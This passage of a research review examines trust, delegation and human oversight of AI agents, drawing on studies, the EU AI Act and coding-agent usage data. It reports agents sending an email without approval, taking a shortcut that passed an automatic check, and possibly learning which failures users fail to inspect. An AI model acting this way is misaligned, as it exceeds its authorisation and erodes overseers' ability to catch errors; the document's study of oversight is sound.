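Three secondary thresholds mark the changes from direct to indirect supervision, from needing only an institution's trust to needing the public's, and from carrying out tasks to shaping strategy. Engin's example of the last is predictive policing software that at first allocates patrols but eventually influences what the police treat as a priority. The code agent could have a similar effect if it always fixed the easiest bugs first.

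The framework describes situations better than it explains them. Process autonomy still combines what the system may do with how much people supervise it, which is the same problem as in H = 1 − A. The first threshold is a change in oversight, so a company crossing it is not evidence of what caused the change. Engin acknowledges that the scales have no validated measures and that nobody has tracked them over time in real deployments. The thresholds are meant to yield testable predictions.

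### Five conditions for legitimate delegation

A company can know who decides and who is answerable and still wonder whether it should have delegated the work. In the workshop paper *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (September 2026), Mateescu argued that delegation is legitimate if the people who delegate can still meaningfully supervise, revise and judge what is done for them. The paper sets five conditions, which the table applies to the online shop.

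| Condition | What the shop would need | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Managers choose which jobs the agent does and can withdraw them | The agent merges changes because of a default setting that nobody chose |
| Bounded scope | Limits on the agent's work, with fresh permission for payment code | A small bug fix grows into new rules for refunds |
| Intelligible oversight | Records that show engineers what the agent did and why | The agent passes work to other agents and nobody can follow the chain |
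| Contestability | Ways to interrupt the agent and to restore the old code | The agent has already emailed the customers |
| Preserved human capacities | Engineers regularly work on the payment code themselves | After two years, nobody at the shop can repair the checkout unaided |

Intelligible oversight requires more than a log. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, gives the example of an agent that reports, "I resolved the merge conflict by keeping the newer version." An engineer cannot tell from the wording whether this is a true account or merely a way to get approval. If the agent adds that the older version still referred to a part of the system that no longer exists, the engineer can check the claim. Lumbroso proposes that every consequential choice should come with the condition under which it would have gone the other way. A second reader should then be able to predict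 from the record what the agent would do if the circumstances changed. Lumbroso illustrates the proposal with three of his own projects, which he says are not controlled evidence.

The fifth condition has the least direct support. Mateescu cites a survey of 666 people in which frequent users of AI tools did worse on critical thinking, but the survey didn't cover delegation to agents, and a correlation doesn't establish that using the tools caused the difference. The shop would also be paying engineers to do work that the agent might do faster. This may still be worthwhile for the payment code, because engineers who no longer understand it can't oversee the agent that maintains it.

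None of the five conditions concerns how well the agent performs. A shop could meet them all with an agent that breaks the checkout every week, so Mateescu presents them as an addition to standards of reliability and safety. The conditions don't require trust either, so engineers can legitimately delegate to the code agent while distrusting it. They can also trust it completely without meeting any of the conditions.

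### Article 14: oversight whatever the level of trust

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, regardless of how much anyone trusts them. That probably excludes the code agent, but it would include an AI system the shop used to screen job applicants. In the text published by the European Commission, the oversight required depends on risk, autonomy and context. An employer who totally trusted the system, and so expected to lose nothing by letting it decide, would still have to provide oversight.

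The article treats trust only as a risk. The people who oversee a system must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system's output automatically or too much. They must also be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

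These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI systems in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. A system already in use by the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

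Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", which takes more than formal authority. Proving this is harder than proving that a stop button exists. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a recruiter can overturn a rejection, but only an experiment could show whether recruiters notice the rejections they should overturn.

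Engin argues that regulators should fit the oversight in Article 14 to the thresholds a system is approaching rather than apply it uniformly. Article 14 already adjusts oversight to autonomy and context, so the thresholds would add detail to this principle without changing it. They would be hard to enforce until someone can measure them.

The law sets a minimum of oversight but can't control how attentively people carry it out. Two employers with the same screening system must give their recruiters the same powers to overrule it, even if one trusts the system and the other doesn't. Recruiters who trust it may still read applications less carefully. A study of such employers might therefore find that trust is unrelated to formal oversight procedures but strongly related to the time recruiters spend on each application.

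### What a three-part account leaves out

Even if the engineers' trust in the code agent, its permissions and the hours they spend reviewing its work all stayed the same for a year, a great deal else could change. A model upgrade might make the agent's code changes too intricate for the reviewers to follow, which would give it more real authority. It might also enable the agent to hide a flaw, which would increase the shop's exposure. A manager might rewrite the agent's instructions, the engineer who built the payment system might leave, and a new contract might make the shop liable for faults that the agent's supplier used to pay for.

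Better measures of autonomy and oversight could capture some of this. Researchers could record what the agent is permitted to do separately from how often it determines the outcome, and judge oversight by the faults reviewers catch as well as the hours they spend. These measures would show that oversight weakened when the engineer left, even if her replacement worked the same hours. The manager's new instructions are harder to include because they change what the agent does without changing its permissions, but a study could at least record when the instructions changed.

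Exposure and accountability are separate from trust, autonomy and oversight. Exposure depends on the agent's abilities, its access and the checks around it, and it can be high whether or not the engineers trust the agent. Accountability depends on contracts and law, and it affects how much checking is worth doing. If the new contract leads the shop to review more changes, researchers who recorded only trust, autonomy and oversight might wrongly conclude that the engineers had lost trust in the agent.

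## Whether people who trust an AI system more delegate more to it

People who trust an AI system more generally say they would delegate more to it. The link is weaker when researchers observe what people actually delegate, and in one small experiment the participants who kept the most control over the work trusted AI more, on average, than those who handed it over. Self-confidence, time pressure, expertise and the chance to correct a mistake also affect delegation, and some of these can change it without changing trust.

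### Trust relative to self-confidence

Researchers first studied the link between trust and delegation in industrial control. In 1992 Lee and Moray reported an experiment in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, by hand or with automatic controllers, and handled faults. They proposed that operators choose between manual and automatic control by comparing their trust in the controllers with their confidence in running the plant themselves. In their second experiment, published in 1994, operators used automation more as their trust in it rose relative to their self-confidence.

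If they are right, two engineers at the online shop could trust the code agent equally and still delegate differently. The one who wrote the payment code might fix a fault herself, while a new recruit might hand it to the agent. A year later the recruit may know the code well enough to take some of that work back, without trusting the agent any less.

In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) also found that participants in two other simulated jobs, managing a warehouse and detecting hostile ships, used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves.

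Lee and See cited the 1992 experiment among several showing that trust affects reliance. But trust ratings alone are a poor guide to behaviour. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both people's trust in automation and their dependence on it. On average, the correlation across people was quite low, so those who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. If the shop switched to a more reliable code agent and only surveyed its engineers' trust, it could easily overestimate how much more work they were handing over.

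Trust and delegation can be weakly correlated across people even if each person delegates more when they trust the system more. For example, deadlines may largely determine how many of an AI agent's changes each engineer merges without reading, but each engineer might still merge more unread changes on the kinds of task where they trust the agent more than usual. To find out, researchers have to question the same people about several tasks.

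Delegating to an AI system may also increase trust in it. As Patton notes, the engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested in 1989 that depending on automation raises trust in it, because people want to trust the things they depend on. Even a strong correlation between trust and delegation would therefore not show that trust had led to delegation.

### How trust and delegation vary from task to task

In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) had 56 participants each complete seven tasks, for a total of 392 trials. In each trial, a participant watched a video of everyday activities, answered a question about the order of events, and then inspected an answer that appeared to come from an AI system. Participants rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4, then chose whether they would have a similar video summarised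 in future without the system, with the system but verifying its output, or by delegating fully to it.

When a participant's trust rating was one point above their own average, their odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times as high (95% confidence interval 7 to 31). For a participant who would otherwise have a 10% chance of delegating fully (odds of 1 to 9), this would raise the chance to about 62%.

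Yet high trust usually stopped short of full delegation. The table gives the share of each choice at every level of trust.

| Trust rating | Trials | Reject the AI system | Use it and verify | Delegate fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 51 | 59% | 39% | 2% |
| 2 | 122 | 46% | 52% | 2% |
| 3 | 153 | 17% | 71% | 12% |
| 4 | 64 | 0% | 58% | 42% |

Chiatti and colleagues counted ratings of 3 and 4 as high trust. In 79.3% of those trials, participants still kept control, mostly by verifying and occasionally by rejecting the system. They delegated fully at a rating of 2 or below only three times. Full delegation seems to have nearly always required some trust, but even the highest rating did not guarantee it.

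Verification became more common as the rating rose from 1 to 3, and less common at 4. The value of a check in the off-switch game also rises and then falls as confidence increases. People who don't trust a system at all have no reason to verify its work, because they won't use it. Someone who goes from rejecting the system to verifying its output both delegates more and checks more. The table pools different people, though, so it can't show that any one participant made this change.

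Delegation also grew during the session, while trust did not. After adjustment for trust, the odds of choosing stronger delegation rose by 22% with each task, or roughly threefold between the first task and the seventh. This estimate is imprecise, and the lower end of its confidence interval is 2%. Participants may have learned the task, grown comfortable with the system or simply got tired, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Adjusting for the particular video barely changed the result, a check that mattered because some participants saw the videos in a fixed order and the later ones might have prompted more delegation.

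Participants reported only what they intended to choose. They did not hand over any work, lose time verifying it or suffer from errors they had missed. They also chose right after rating their trust, which may have encouraged them to give consistent answers. And if trust is a willingness to depend on a system, asking people how much they trust it is nearly the same as asking whether they would delegate fully. Chiatti and colleagues accept that intentions are not enough, and propose recording delegation as it happens.

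The participants were engineering students and researchers at the Politecnico di Milano, with an average age of 24, and four-fifths studied computer science. The platform assigned each new participant to the version of the experiment with the fewest people, rather than at random. The lack of random assignment weakens comparisons between versions more than it weakens the main result, which compares participants with themselves.

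### Trust and hypothetical tasks in everyday life

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed a broader group of 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each respondent considered nine of 45 jobs, such as booking travel, scheduling appointments or giving support in emotional distress. They rated how much they would trust an AI agent with each job and how much of it they would want the agent to do, from none to all of it. With each additional point of trust, the odds of wanting the agent to do more of the job tripled, after adjustment for privacy concerns, expected savings and several other factors.

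That looks like a much weaker effect than the fifteenfold one from Milan, but the two ratios measure different things. The Milan ratio describes a change in one person, while the survey's describes an average over everyone. The two differ greatly when people have very different starting points, as the Milan participants did. A standard approximation converts the first kind into the second:

β* = β / √(1 + 0.346·σ²)

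β is the logarithm of the one-person odds ratio and σ² is the variance in people's starting points. With Chiatti and colleagues' values (β = 2.71, σ² = 19.08), β* is about 0.98, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.7, close to the survey's 3.03. The studies used different questions and adjusted for different things, so the match is partly luck, but their estimates of the effect's size don't conflict.

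Respondents' views on how much human collaboration a job needed had no detectable relation to how much of it they wanted the agent to do. Someone could want an agent to do nearly everything and still want to stay involved. One respondent wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues call this preference bounded autonomy. But only 8.8% of the written answers they analysed explicitly asked for a chance to review, approve or overrule the agent's work, so the survey is better evidence that people separate delegation from involvement than that most insist on approval.

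### When people have to live with the choice

Neither group had anything to lose, which may matter a great deal. Chancey and Handley, in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, proposed that trust influences dependence only when the operator has a salient choice and faces some risk. Mayer and colleagues also treat risk as essential in their account of trust between people.

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with 16 AI agents. On one type of question, an agent could answer for its team without showing anyone its answer first. A wrong answer could cost the team points and shut it out of the question. The team could mute the agent between questions, which stopped it from answering alone for the rest of the game. One team muted an agent right after it answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when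 the correct answer was Christ.

An agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team would mute it. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their agents active throughout. But only 9% of the decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came too late, often after the agent had already lost points.

Muted agents could still help with a second type of question, where the team gave its own answer, saw two agents' answers and then made a final choice. A team could therefore take away an agent's autonomy but keep using its knowledge, just as the online shop might stop its code agent from merging changes but still ask it to diagnose faults.

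Self-confidence mattered here, as it had in the pasteurisation plant. When a team's first answer was wrong and at least one agent had given the right one, confident teams kept their answer 17% of the time, compared with 1% for unsure teams. An agent's reputation seems to have mattered much less. One researcher watched recordings of the games and noted why teams revised their answers when they had a real choice to make. Agreement between the two agents accounted for 55% of these decisions, the players' own knowledge for about a third, and a particular agent's reputation for only 2%.

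Gor and colleagues inferred trust from what teams did instead of asking players to rate it. The tournaments are therefore good evidence of what makes people rely on an agent, but they can't show how closely reliance follows trust. An unsure team may accept an agent's answer because it trusts the agent or because it has no better idea.

### Professionals who trusted the agent and kept control

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) measured trust among 20 professionals at a large technology company, then watched them work for 30 minutes with a coding agent on a task from a hiring test for data scientists. Participants had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data did not record who had left, so they first had to define a proxy for leaving. Without guidance, the agent tended to build the proxy from the same variables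 it then used as predictors, which made the model look extremely accurate even though it had not predicted anything.

Participants who left the implementation to the agent completed 68% of the required work on average, against 27% for those who steered it themselves. Ma and colleagues state in their abstract that heavy delegators were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weak. The heavy delegators' work scored 52% for validity, against 62% for participants who steered, and the paper reports no significant result for that difference. Of the 15 participants who built a model, 11 fell into the trap without noticing.

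Delegation was much more clearly related to understanding. Two researchers rated how involved each participant had stayed, and the more involved participants were better able to explain their model afterwards (a correlation of 0.73). Two designers handed in complete work but could not answer any of the questions about it.

In a study by Ma and colleagues, the participants who delegated more to the AI agent trusted it less on average. The study published a trust score for each participant, on a scale where zero is the group's average. The 13 people who left the implementation to the agent averaged −0.21, and the six who steered it themselves averaged +0.68. The most trusting participant explored the data first and directed the agent's method. The least trusting, a designer with little experience of data science, handed the agent the work. She said, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it.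 But I need to."

Expertise explains part of this reversal. The experts tended to trust AI more, and they also knew enough to direct it. But trust minus expertise, a rough measure of how each person's trust compares with their self-confidence, doesn't separate the two groups either. The sample was only 20 people, and the trust score was based partly on how comfortable they felt about delegating, so the reversal may reflect who happened to take part. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that trust alone determines how much people delegate.

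The experiment is also a reason to doubt surveys that ask people how much they intend to delegate. Before starting, participants rated how involved they normally stay when they work with AI. During the task, seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said, and none was more involved. Of the eight experts, three were less involved and five were more involved. However, the ratings described their usual work, and some of the gap may be due to the unfamiliar task.

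Participants with higher trust at the start were more confident in their work at the end (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid than that of other participants.

### Stakes and whether an action can be undone

When people decide how much to delegate, they may care more about whether they can still prevent harm than about how much is at stake. In *Assistant or Actor*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 the agent's success, their trust in it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

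| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Pochampally and colleagues considered the assignment the highest-stakes task, yet students trusted the agent with it about as much as with the schedule. The agent only identified the right file, so students could check its choice before submitting anything. By contrast, the email reached another person and nobody could take it back. All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent it without asking.

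Pochampally and colleagues call it "delegation regret" when people accept the quality of an agent's work but wish it had not acted without their authorisation. This can happen even after an explicit instruction, as with one student who had told the agent to send the email but still thought a person should review it first. The email task also had the lowest success rating, so poorer work may partly explain the lost trust and the wish to approve. The researchers chose the tasks and told the students to use the agent, so the ratings measure what the students wanted rather than what they would have delegated.

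In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, a job's effect on respondents' own well-being or identity did not predict how much of the job they wanted an agent to do, and neither did its effect on other people. This is weaker evidence against the importance of stakes than it seems, because the analysis adjusted for trust. If people delegate less of a high-stakes job because they trust an agent less with it, adjusting for trust hides that effect of the stakes. Respondents trusted agents least with mental health and emotional support, and also wanted them to do the smallest share of the work there.

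### Effort and expertise

People also delegate to save effort. In Huang and colleagues' model, for example, a worker hands over a task to save effort although the AI system does it worse than he would. Patton's experiments suggest that how hard the work feels matters. In the warehouse task, making the job more demanding changed neither participants' self-confidence nor their use of automation. In the ship-detection task, which had four levels of difficulty, participants' use of automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels. In a third experiment, participants' own sense of their workload influenced their use of automation, as did changes in their trust relative to their self-confidence.

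At the online shop, a busy week could therefore increase delegation without changing trust. Money has a similar effect to effort. Survey respondents wanted more automation when they expected it to save them money, with trust held constant.

Expertise can reduce delegation, because experts are more able to do the work themselves, or increase it, because they are more able to direct an agent and judge its output. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, five of the six people who steered the agent were experts, compared with three of the 13 who left the implementation to it. One of those three experts handed everything to several agents working in parallel and ran out of time to review the result. "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," he said. Experts could explain their models better than novices on average, but three of the eight experts scored zero.

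Expertise in a task is also different from skill at using AI. Among the quiz teams, Gor and colleagues found that skill at answering questions did not predict skill at using the agents' answers. Strong teams sometimes ignored good suggestions, and weak ones sometimes replaced a correct answer with a bad suggestion.

### Personal meaning and the power to adjust

Some people keep a task because they value doing it. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, each extra point of worry that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling lowered the odds of wanting more automation by 20%, regardless of how much the respondent trusted the agent. An engineer who enjoys designing the shop's pages may keep that work even if she thinks the agent would do it well. Improving the agent might not change her mind, and a study that recorded only trust and delegation would make her look distrustful.

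People may also delegate more if they can correct the result. In work cited by Wheeler and colleagues, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it still does better than humans. Their later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Castelfranchi and Falcone similarly argue that control can make up for a lack of confidence in the system.

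In a similar setup in the Milan experiment, half of the participants saw the AI system's answer with an editable graph of the people, objects and actions in the video. All of them interacted with the graph, and more than half changed or deleted something. After adjustment for trust, participants who saw the graph also chose stronger forms of delegation than those who saw only text, but the groups were small and uneven, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The graph did not reliably make participants' choices match their trust more closely, and Chiatti and colleagues warn against treating access to such a graph as evidence of better-calibrated oversight.

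## What greater autonomy does to human oversight

When people let an AI agent do more on its own, they approve fewer of its actions in advance and rely more on watching it and stepping in. In the long run, this may leave them less able to tell when to step in. Usage data from AI coding tools provide evidence of the shift away from advance approval. The decline in people's ability to tell when to step in has a long history in aviation and factory control, but researchers have only begun to measure it for AI agents.

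### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and its API, the interface through which other firms build on its models. At the time of the study, users had to approve each of Claude Code's actions by default, but they could turn on auto-approval to let it work without asking. They could also interrupt it at any time.

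People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. Interruptions also increased with experience, from about 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Autonomy and intervention therefore rose together, which contradicts the formula H = 1 − A.

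Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users switch from approval to monitoring, which relies on interruptions to correct the agent.

This change of method could account for the entire increase in interruptions. Suppose that all users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they use auto-approval. If 20% of sessions use auto-approval, the overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%. If 40% do, it is 9%. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that all sessions have the same number of turns, but experienced users may be watching no more closely than new ones. Total intervention may even have fallen, because new users can also correct the agent by refusing to approve an action.

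Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. In a sample of 500,000, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped the agent because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

The agent also limits its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It usually asked users for information or to choose between approaches, and only 11% of its stops were requests for approval.

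Anthropic found a related pattern among businesses using its API, where people were involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. One likely reason for the difference is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls approving every step impossible for long chains of actions. It recommends requiring human decisions at set points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and requiring fewer approvals once an agent has proved reliable.

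### Other explanations for the usage data

Experienced users may interrupt more turns because their turns last longer. If people interrupt at a constant rate per minute, turns about 1.8 times as long would raise the share of turns interrupted from 5% to 9%. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. But these figures combine all users, so they don't show whether turns lengthen with experience.

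Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Anthropic raises this possibility, and it found that people interrupt more often when tasks are complex. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare new and experienced users on tasks of similar difficulty.

People who reach 750 sessions are those who kept using the tool, and they may have been more likely to auto-approve from the start. For example, 20 of 100 new users might always auto-approve while the other 80 never do. If 16 of the first group and 24 of the second stay, the proportion who auto-approve doubles to 40% without anybody changing their habits. Following the same people from their first session would show how much of the increase came from changes in behaviour. Some users may also have taken a while to discover the setting, or to bother changing it.

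Anthropic interpreted the gradual rise in auto-approval as "a steady accumulation of trust", but it did not measure trust. Users who were tired of approving actions would also have turned on auto-approval.

Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, interventions fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Users have fewer reasons to intervene when an agent is better, so the number of interventions, like the number of code changes engineers reject, is a poor measure of vigilance on its own.

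Anthropic also cautions that software is unusually easy to oversee, because people can test and compare it before release. In fields such as law or medicine, where checking a result may take as much expertise as producing it, people may be slower to stop approving each step.

### How overseers lose the ability to step in

Anyone who lets an agent run and intervenes only when necessary must be able to recognise a fault and know what to do about it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation erodes both abilities. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automated whatever they could and left operators to watch for faults and take over in an emergency.

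Skills fade without practice. An experienced operator adjusts a process with a few well-timed actions, but after a long period of only watching, they may handle it like a beginner. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which is when the job demands the most skill. Their knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of operators, unlike those of her day, would never have run their plants by hand.

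The online shop could face the same problem if it hires engineers who have only ever reviewed the code agent's changes. Users of Claude Code, a similar agent, already average 20 hours a week with it, according to a later analysis by Anthropic.

An engineer can keep up her skills and still lack what researchers call situation awareness, an up-to-date understanding of what a system is doing and is likely to do next. This understanding takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. If the shop's checkout fails at midnight, after the agent has made thirty changes that the engineer hasn't followed, she has to work out what those changes did before she can safely undo any of them.

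Operators' attention also lapses. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, she argued that if a company has automated a decision because the computer makes it better than a person would, the person has no reliable way to check the computer's decisions in real time.

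Even people who are paying attention are prone to automation bias. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) links this bias to anchoring, people's tendency to agree more readily with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. The paper cites research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Experts are particularly vulnerable when they work slightly outside their own field, for example when they use an agent to write code in an unfamiliar programming language.

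People can come to approve requests out of habit, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission requests. This is weak evidence of inattention, since most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

According to Hyrax, a software vendor, human testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands in a test, or about 14%. They blocked roughly 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline during the session.

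Anthropic had a reason to publicise the weakness of manual approval, because it was replacing manual approval with its own automated check. People may also be more careful with their own files than in a test. But if the figures are roughly right, users who turned off approvals lost much less protection than the number of requests would suggest. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so people may still exercise judgement when decisions are larger and less frequent.

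### What experiments on automation found

Bainbridge's argument has held up fairly well in experiments. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. It ranked the degrees of automation and the results within each experiment, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched, on a scale from −1 (the outcome always fell as automation increased) to +1 (it always rose).

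| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when it fails and a person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as operators rate it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally helped when it worked and hurt when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. The evidence is strongest for the benefit when automation works. The results for awareness and workload varied a lot between experiments, and the workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

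The trade-off was sharper in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. More automation correlated with better performance while the automation worked (+0.68) and worse performance after it failed (−0.90), although apparently only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure. This suggests that letting the online shop's code agent choose the repair would weaken the engineers' ability to take over more than letting it diagnose the fault would.

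These correlations describe how consistently performance changed, not by how much. Most participants were students. The failures were complete breakdowns, whereas an AI agent is more likely to keep working and get something subtly wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the meta-analysis, doubt that experimental data can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system.

*From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) describes an "automation conundrum", in which operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when needed as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable. Improving the system therefore makes each remaining failure harder to handle, but it may still reduce the total damage. Suppose the code agent's serious failures fall from ten a year to two, while the share that engineers handle well drops from 80% to 50%. The engineers would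 then handle one failure a year badly instead of two.

The remaining failures may also be harder to spot. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 experienced users about the ways AI agents depart from what their users expect. Participants rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice. The survey collected opinions and did not test what people notice. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than other participants did, perhaps because people know only about the failures they noticed.

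### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues apply the older argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user wants to finish a task but also has to check how the agent does it. Checking properly means following the agent's plans, reasoning, tool use and intermediate results, which it may produce faster than anyone can read. The more work the agent does, the less the user practises the judgement that checking requires.

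They also describe how training could make the problem worse. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and may evaluate agents by how often they complete tasks or displease users. A tired user may approve a plan because it reads well, and if the developer counts that approval as a success, training can favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. Users of the next version then have even less reason to look closely, although nobody intended this. An agent might also learn which failures its users are unlikely to inspect.

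This feedback loop is a hypothesis. To test it, a developer could check whether successive versions of an agent win approval more easily without describing their work more accurately. Much of the evidence for the wider argument is also indirect. It includes research on older forms of automation, developers' own accounts of boredom, and an initial study that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The decline in Hyrax's figures happened within a single session, so it is better evidence of tiredness, which a break might cure, than of a lasting loss of skill.

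One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents need authority to act, whereas search engines only return results for users to judge, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users offers some support for the objection only if those users are stopping the agent at the right moments, which nobody has established.

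Another objection is that better-aligned AI systems will need less oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this objection relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They add that training on users' preferences is no substitute for those advances, because people like fluent and agreeable output even when it makes them less sceptical.

### Keeping overseers able to oversee

Mitchell and colleagues divide their remedies into six groups. The last column of the table applies them to the online shop.

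| Group | Purpose | In the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Make people think before they approve | The engineer records her own diagnosis before she sees the agent's |
| Decision design | Save attention for choices that need judgement | The agent completes a set of related changes, and she reviews them together |
| Behavioural monitoring | Measure how well people are checking | A manager plants a harmless fault to see whether she finds it |
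| Training and exercises | Maintain skill and scepticism | She regularly repairs a payment fault without the agent |
| Workload and scheduling | Limit fatigue | Two engineers take turns reviewing and writing code |
| Role design | Choose able reviewers and reward careful work | Her bonus doesn't depend on how many changes she approves |

Some of these ideas are old. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. She pointed out that the most successful automated systems might need the most investment in training, because their operators get little practice on the job.

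The remedies also have drawbacks. Monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the results to judge the reviewers' performance. Early evidence suggests that people may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI. Planted faults could also make engineers stop trusting the system, which is why Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert. The shop could reduce this risk by telling its engineers that some faults are planted and revealing which ones after each review.

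In July 2026, the research institute Data & Society published a related report, *The Oversight Fallacy*, in which Passi and Singh argue that a human in the loop can intervene effectively only by knowing enough about the agent, seeing its actions clearly enough and having real control over it. Someone with a pause button also has to know when to press it. Passi co-wrote both works, so they are not independent.

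Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing AI agents on routine research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average speed for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer passed the automatic check. The researchers found the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

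Examining every step can be impractical, however. In another study that Passi and Singh cite, five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. A well-chosen display can make checking much quicker. One of the laboratory's researchers looked at a graph of a walking fly's front legs, which should move alternately. If they didn't, something had already gone wrong. But the graph could still look plausible if the agent had matched every label to the wrong video frame, which can happen because one programming language counts from zero and another from one.

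Users can also prevent some mistakes before an agent starts, by restricting its access or giving it more detailed instructions. The laboratory's researchers disagreed about how much detail to give, because an agent with too little might choose a bad method, while providing too much would mean the scientists had done a good part of the work themselves.

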